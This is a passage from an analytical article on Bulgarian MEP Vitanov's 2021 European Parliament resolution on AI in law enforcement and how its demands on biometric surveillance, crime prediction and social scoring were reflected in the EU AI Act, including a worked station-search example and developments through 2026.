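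The result, 377 to 248 with 62 abstentions, was almost exactly the same split as LIBE's 36 to 24 with 6 abstentions. In both votes, about 55% were in favour, 36% were against and 9% abstained, so neither the EPP nor Vitanov had gained ground over the summer.

Members rejected the amendment to paragraph 31 by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to Breyer. Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* gives the same figures, but the site got them from Breyer by email, so it does not confirm them independently. They are plausible because they add up to 692 votes, close to the 687 in the final vote. If the figures are right, at least 26 members who voted to keep the ban did not vote for the resolution as a whole. Parltrack lists the votes on the other two amendments without their results.

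According to Rogal, the EPP voted against the report with only seven exceptions, while S&D, Renew Europe and the Greens/European Free Alliance supported it unanimously. Pagazaurtundúa, from one of the supporting groups, had told the plenary that she had doubts about the moratorium but wanted to keep working on the basis of the report.

The EPP, the largest group, had too few members to supply all 248 votes against. Many of the others probably came from ECR and the far-right Identity and Democracy group. Speaking for ECR, Jurzyca had criticised the report, and Jean-Lin Lacapelle, for Identity and Democracy, had accused it of being lax towards criminals and lecturing the police. The Left probably voted mostly in favour, since Ernst had praised the report on the group's behalf and promised to oppose the EPP amendments.

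### Reactions

Vitanov said after the vote that Parliament had sent a clear signal that fundamental rights are unconditional, with "no ifs, no maybes". JURIST's *European Parliament adopts resolution to ban biometric identification and mass surveillance* (2021) quotes a similar statement, in which he turned immediately to the call for a moratorium. Describing rights as unconditional is hard to reconcile with that call, because the moratorium was conditional. EU law also allows limits on most fundamental rights, including privacy, if they are necessary and proportionate.

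Breyer called the vote "historic", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) reported. *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), a press release from his group, Greens/EFA, said that facial surveillance has error rates of "up to 99%". The figure probably refers to the share of alerts that are false, but a reader could easily think the software gets nearly every face wrong.

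Fair Trials and European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, also welcomed the vote. European Digital Rights thought the report could influence the debates on the AI Act, according to Computer Weekly.

The EPP issued no press statement. Rogal suggests it may not have seen a need to, because Johansson's position was already closer to its own than to Vitanov's. Rogal's article quotes only politicians, none of whom spoke for the police. Johansson and several EPP members described what officers need, but their remarks do not show what police forces or their unions thought of the resolution.

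Johansson defended the Commission's approach in the debate, before the Commission sent its formal reply. She defended both the strict requirements for high-risk uses and the narrow exceptions to its ban on live identification. Brando Benifei, the Italian S&D member drafting the Internal Market Committee's report on the AI Act, said in the same debate that Parliament should delete those exceptions.

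## Vitanov and the AI Act, and what of his report became law

The AI Act was already under negotiation when Parliament adopted Vitanov's report. Two committees handled the Act jointly, with Brando Benifei of S&D as lead negotiator for the Internal Market Committee and Dragoş Tudorache of Renew Europe for LIBE. Vitanov was S&D's shadow rapporteur, according to a briefing by the European Parliament (2024). S&D Group's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds* places him in LIBE. His group probably wanted its own representative there because Tudorache belonged to a different group.

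Benifei and Tudorache wrote Parliament's draft and led its talks with the member states. Shadow rapporteurs do most of their bargaining in private, so Vitanov may have achieved things that left no record, but his amendments and speeches are the strongest evidence of what he wanted.

### His amendments to the list of bans

Members of the two committees tabled about 3,000 amendments in 2022. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023) records who signed them. Vitanov's name comes first on at least 23 amendments to Article 5, the list of forbidden uses. Parltrack's *279 Amendments of Juan Fernando LÓPEZ AGUILAR related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes their wording because López Aguilar, the Spanish member who chaired LIBE, also signed them.

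The most far-reaching amendment rewrote the ban on remote biometric identification. The Commission's version had three weaknesses, according to EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022): it covered only live recognition, it applied only to the police, and it had wide exceptions. Vitanov and his co-signatories removed all three. Their text would have banned anyone from selling or using such systems in public or private places, or online.

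The amendment was much stricter than the 2021 moratorium, which had an exemption for identifying victims of crime. Read literally, the amendment might even have stopped police from identifying an abused child in a picture they found online.

Other amendments turned demands from the resolution into legal clauses, including bans on police use of private face databases and on scoring citizens. Vitanov went further on crime prediction than in 2021 by including forecasts about places. His amendment on courts was narrower than the resolution, covering only systems that automate binding decisions and not software that merely proposes them. He also wanted to ban lie detectors, emotion recognition and several uses of AI in asylum and border control.

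Many of Vitanov's colleagues wanted the same things. Ten sets of signatories, including both lead negotiators, tabled identical amendments deleting the exception for missing children and other victims. Benifei also co-signed three of Vitanov's amendments, on face scraping, private face databases and automated judicial decisions.

In a committee debate on 30 June 2022, Vitanov said his group wanted the Act "to cover the widest possible area", as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, wanted to leave out some static algorithms. The dispute matters for crime forecasting because much of it uses classic statistics. The final definition of AI covers systems that infer their outputs from the data they receive, so a simple points score whose rules were written by people may fall outside the Act.

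Vitanov also spoke for nearly five minutes at a meeting of MEPs and digital rights groups before Parliament settled its position. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* does not quote him but says all speakers wanted a strict ban. Birgit Sippel, a German S&D member who had signed all 23 of his amendments, said there that she would not accept such systems even if they made no errors.

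### How Parliament won a full ban and gave it up

Tudorache was at first an obstacle to a ban. Renew Europe had voted unanimously for Vitanov's report, but in early 2022 Tudorache still saw a legitimate role for facial recognition in policing. That September he said that most of his group now supported a ban, because exemptions for the police would be very hard to control. According to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, this shift gave the ban a majority.

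The member states were moving in the opposite direction. According to *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024), the Council agreed its position in December 2022. That position kept the Commission's exceptions and added one for threats to critical infrastructure.

On 11 May 2023 Parliament's two committees rejected an EPP proposal to allow live recognition in exceptional cases. The EPP obtained one concession, which let police identify people in recordings of public places if a court gave permission. The committees also voted to ban crime forecasts about both places and individuals, Computer Weekly reported. Vitanov had proposed this ban a year earlier.

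The EPP tried again in plenary a month later, with amendments to allow live searches for missing people, terrorists and suspects in serious crimes. In the debate on 13 June, Vitanov warned that "those who want to hide will succeed and innocent people will pay the price", according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. He was right about careful criminals, who can cover their faces or avoid the cameras, but plenty of criminals are careless, and a missing child is usually not hiding from the police. His 2021 argument about anonymity in a crowd was stronger.

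Parliament rejected the EPP's amendments the next day and adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban* reported. The position included a full ban on live identification in public. Negotiations with the Council began that evening.

In the deal of 9 December 2023, Parliament gave up a full ban and accepted live recognition by police in exceptional cases. Amnesty International said in *EU*, a statement on the deal, that Parliament had succumbed to pressure from the member states. Parliament's resistance did make the exceptions narrower than in the Commission's proposal. The list of offences for which police may use live recognition to look for a suspect shrank from 32 to 16, and corruption and fraud were among those removed. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years,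 instead of three.

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. In an S&D Group release that day, Vitanov said the group should be proud of having protected fundamental rights despite "immense pressure" from industry and some member states, and Benifei said it had defended those rights "without making any concessions". Benifei's claim was plainly untrue of live facial recognition. In June 2023, the group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* had listed a ban on real-time facial recognition in public first among the group's achievements. The March 2024 release does not mention facial recognition.

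### The resolution compared with the Act

| What Parliament asked for in 2021 | What the AI Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop identifying people by their faces: live | Bans this in public places, with three exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) | Partly met |
| Police stop identifying people by their faces: in recordings | Allows it, in many cases with authorisation (Article 26(10)) | Refused |
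| No predictions about who will offend | Bans them if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) | Partly met |
| No police use of private face databases | Bans building face databases by untargeted scraping (Article 5(1)(e)) | Partly met |
| No mass scoring of citizens | Bans scores that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment (Article 5(1)(c)) | Met |
| No AI that proposes judicial decisions | Allows it as a high-risk use (Annex III) | Refused |
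| Compulsory impact assessments, published where possible | Makes public bodies carry them out, but police need not publish them (Article 27) | Partly met |
| Public registers of the systems police use | Puts police entries in a closed part of an EU database (Article 49) | Refused |

The scope of the Act's ban on crime prediction depends heavily on the word "solely". Police may not use software that rates a man as a likely burglar only because of his age, address and debts. They may use software to help assess someone whom objective facts, such as a fingerprint at the scene, already connect with a crime. Tools like HART and COMPAS, which also consider past offences, are probably legal as high-risk systems. Benifei therefore overstated the result when he said AI would not be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime. The final ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places, so police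 may still use software to decide which streets to patrol.

The ban on scraping applies to building or expanding a database. It does not clearly stop an officer from searching one that a company has already built, though older law may. In 2021, before the AI Act existed, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview AI.

Parliament came closest to getting what it wanted on social scoring. The Commission had proposed a ban that applied only to public authorities, but the final ban also covers companies. It still allows scores that affect people only in the context the data came from, if the effect is proportionate to what they did.

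The Act also drops the resolution's odd distinction between gait and faces. Its rules on remote identification apply equally to both.

### Looking for a robbery suspect at a station

Suppose police want to find a named man whom they suspect of robbery, and a witness says he passes through the main station on weekday mornings. (The case is invented.)

Police can use live recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it, because the exceptions in the Act don't give them any powers by themselves. The offence also has to be on the Act's list. The list includes "organised or armed robbery", so the offence qualifies if the man used a knife to try to rob someone. If he snatched a bag alone and unarmed, police can't use live recognition to look for him.

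Before switching on the cameras, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. They then need permission from a judge or an independent authority, who decides whether the search is necessary and proportionate. A judge might ask why two officers with a photograph couldn't wait at the entrance. If the judge agrees, the permission might cover only this station, from 7 to 9 a.m. for a week. In an emergency, the police can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

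The system may search only for people whom the police have specifically targeted. This also reduces false alerts, which increase with the number of faces on the list. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, checking 100,000 passers-by a day against a list of 1,000 people would take 100 million comparisons and produce about 100 false alerts a day. With one person on the list, it would produce about one false alert every ten days. The system would still process the face of everyone who walked past, which was Vitanov's main objection.

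If the cameras miss the man, police can search the station's recordings afterwards. The Act does not require a listed offence or a minimum sentence for this. Police need authorisation within 48 hours to look for a known suspect, but none to initially identify an unknown one from facts directly linked to the offence. So they could use yesterday's recordings to find the unarmed bag-snatcher, although they may not look for him live. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. But it gives demonstrators who fear being identified a week later much less protection than Vitanov wanted.

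### How much came from the resolution

There is some documentary evidence that the report reached the people who wrote the law. The Commission's explanatory memorandum of April 2021 mentions a parliamentary resolution on AI in criminal matters. LIBE had not yet voted, and the footnote cites the draft report, originally Ciuhodaru's. A recital in the final Act cites a different resolution, on the ethics of AI from October 2020, as the source of Parliament's request for ethical principles. Even López Aguilar, in an amendment rewriting that recital, kept the reference without adding Vitanov's resolution.

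The University of Luxembourg's *AI in law enforcement and criminal justice contexts* (2025) finds that the Act "echoes" some of the resolution's suggestions: technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and impact assessments. The Commission had already proposed the first three when Parliament voted, so the similarity doesn't prove that the resolution influenced the Act. The resolution is more likely to have influenced the requirement for an impact assessment. Benifei complained in 2022 that the Commission's proposal lacked one, and S&D, whose members had written the report, pressed for it. But digital rights groups had campaigned for it too, as Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* shows.

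The case that Vitanov's report influenced the Act is weaker on biometrics. On 18 June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called in a joint opinion for a general ban on recognising people in public by their faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and other signals. Eleven days later LIBE voted on a report with almost the same list, apart from faces. The negotiators may well have taken the list from the authorities. That would explain why the resolution was stricter about gait than about faces, for which it already had a moratorium.

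Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of 76 organisations, also lobbied MEPs before they tabled their amendments to the Act. It called the ban in the Commission's proposal "a direct result" of civil society's work, though any campaign has an incentive to claim such credit. Still, EDRi lists five demands that the coalition put to MEPs, and Vitanov's amendments met all five. On biometrics, the campaign's influence on Vitanov is easier to see than his influence on the Act.

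Tudorache's change of mind is another reason for doubt. If the 2021 vote had committed Renew Europe to a ban, he would not have had to persuade his group, or be persuaded himself, in 2022. The resolution probably helped by showing that a majority was possible, but that majority had to form again before Parliament could include a ban in its negotiating position.

### The rules in late 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on them, which do not bind the courts. According to the guidelines, police may not use live recognition in a country that has no law permitting it, and forecasts of crime in particular places generally fall outside the ban on crime prediction. Since August 2025 companies that break the bans have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state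 decides whether to fine its own authorities. There seems to be no public record of a fine for illegal live recognition by police.

The rules on recordings, impact assessments and registers belong to the high-risk part of the Act, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission then proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Parliament's committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to back postponing some high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The committees also wanted to ban "nudifier" systems, which make fake naked pictures of real people. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March as a negotiating position, and the postponement also needed the Council's agreement. A delay would let police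 search recordings for longer without being subject to the Act's authorisation rule, although data protection law would still apply.

Hungary has come closest to the situation Vitanov described in 2021. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Critics argued that using it live during a march would break the AI Act, since attending a banned march is not one of the 16 offences. If police used it later on recordings, the ban on live recognition would not apply.

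Budapest Pride took place that June despite a police ban, and far more people came than in earlier years. This suggests that the threat of facial recognition will not stop most people from protesting, though many came to defy the government, and nobody knows how many others stayed at home. The police later said they would not take action against attendees.
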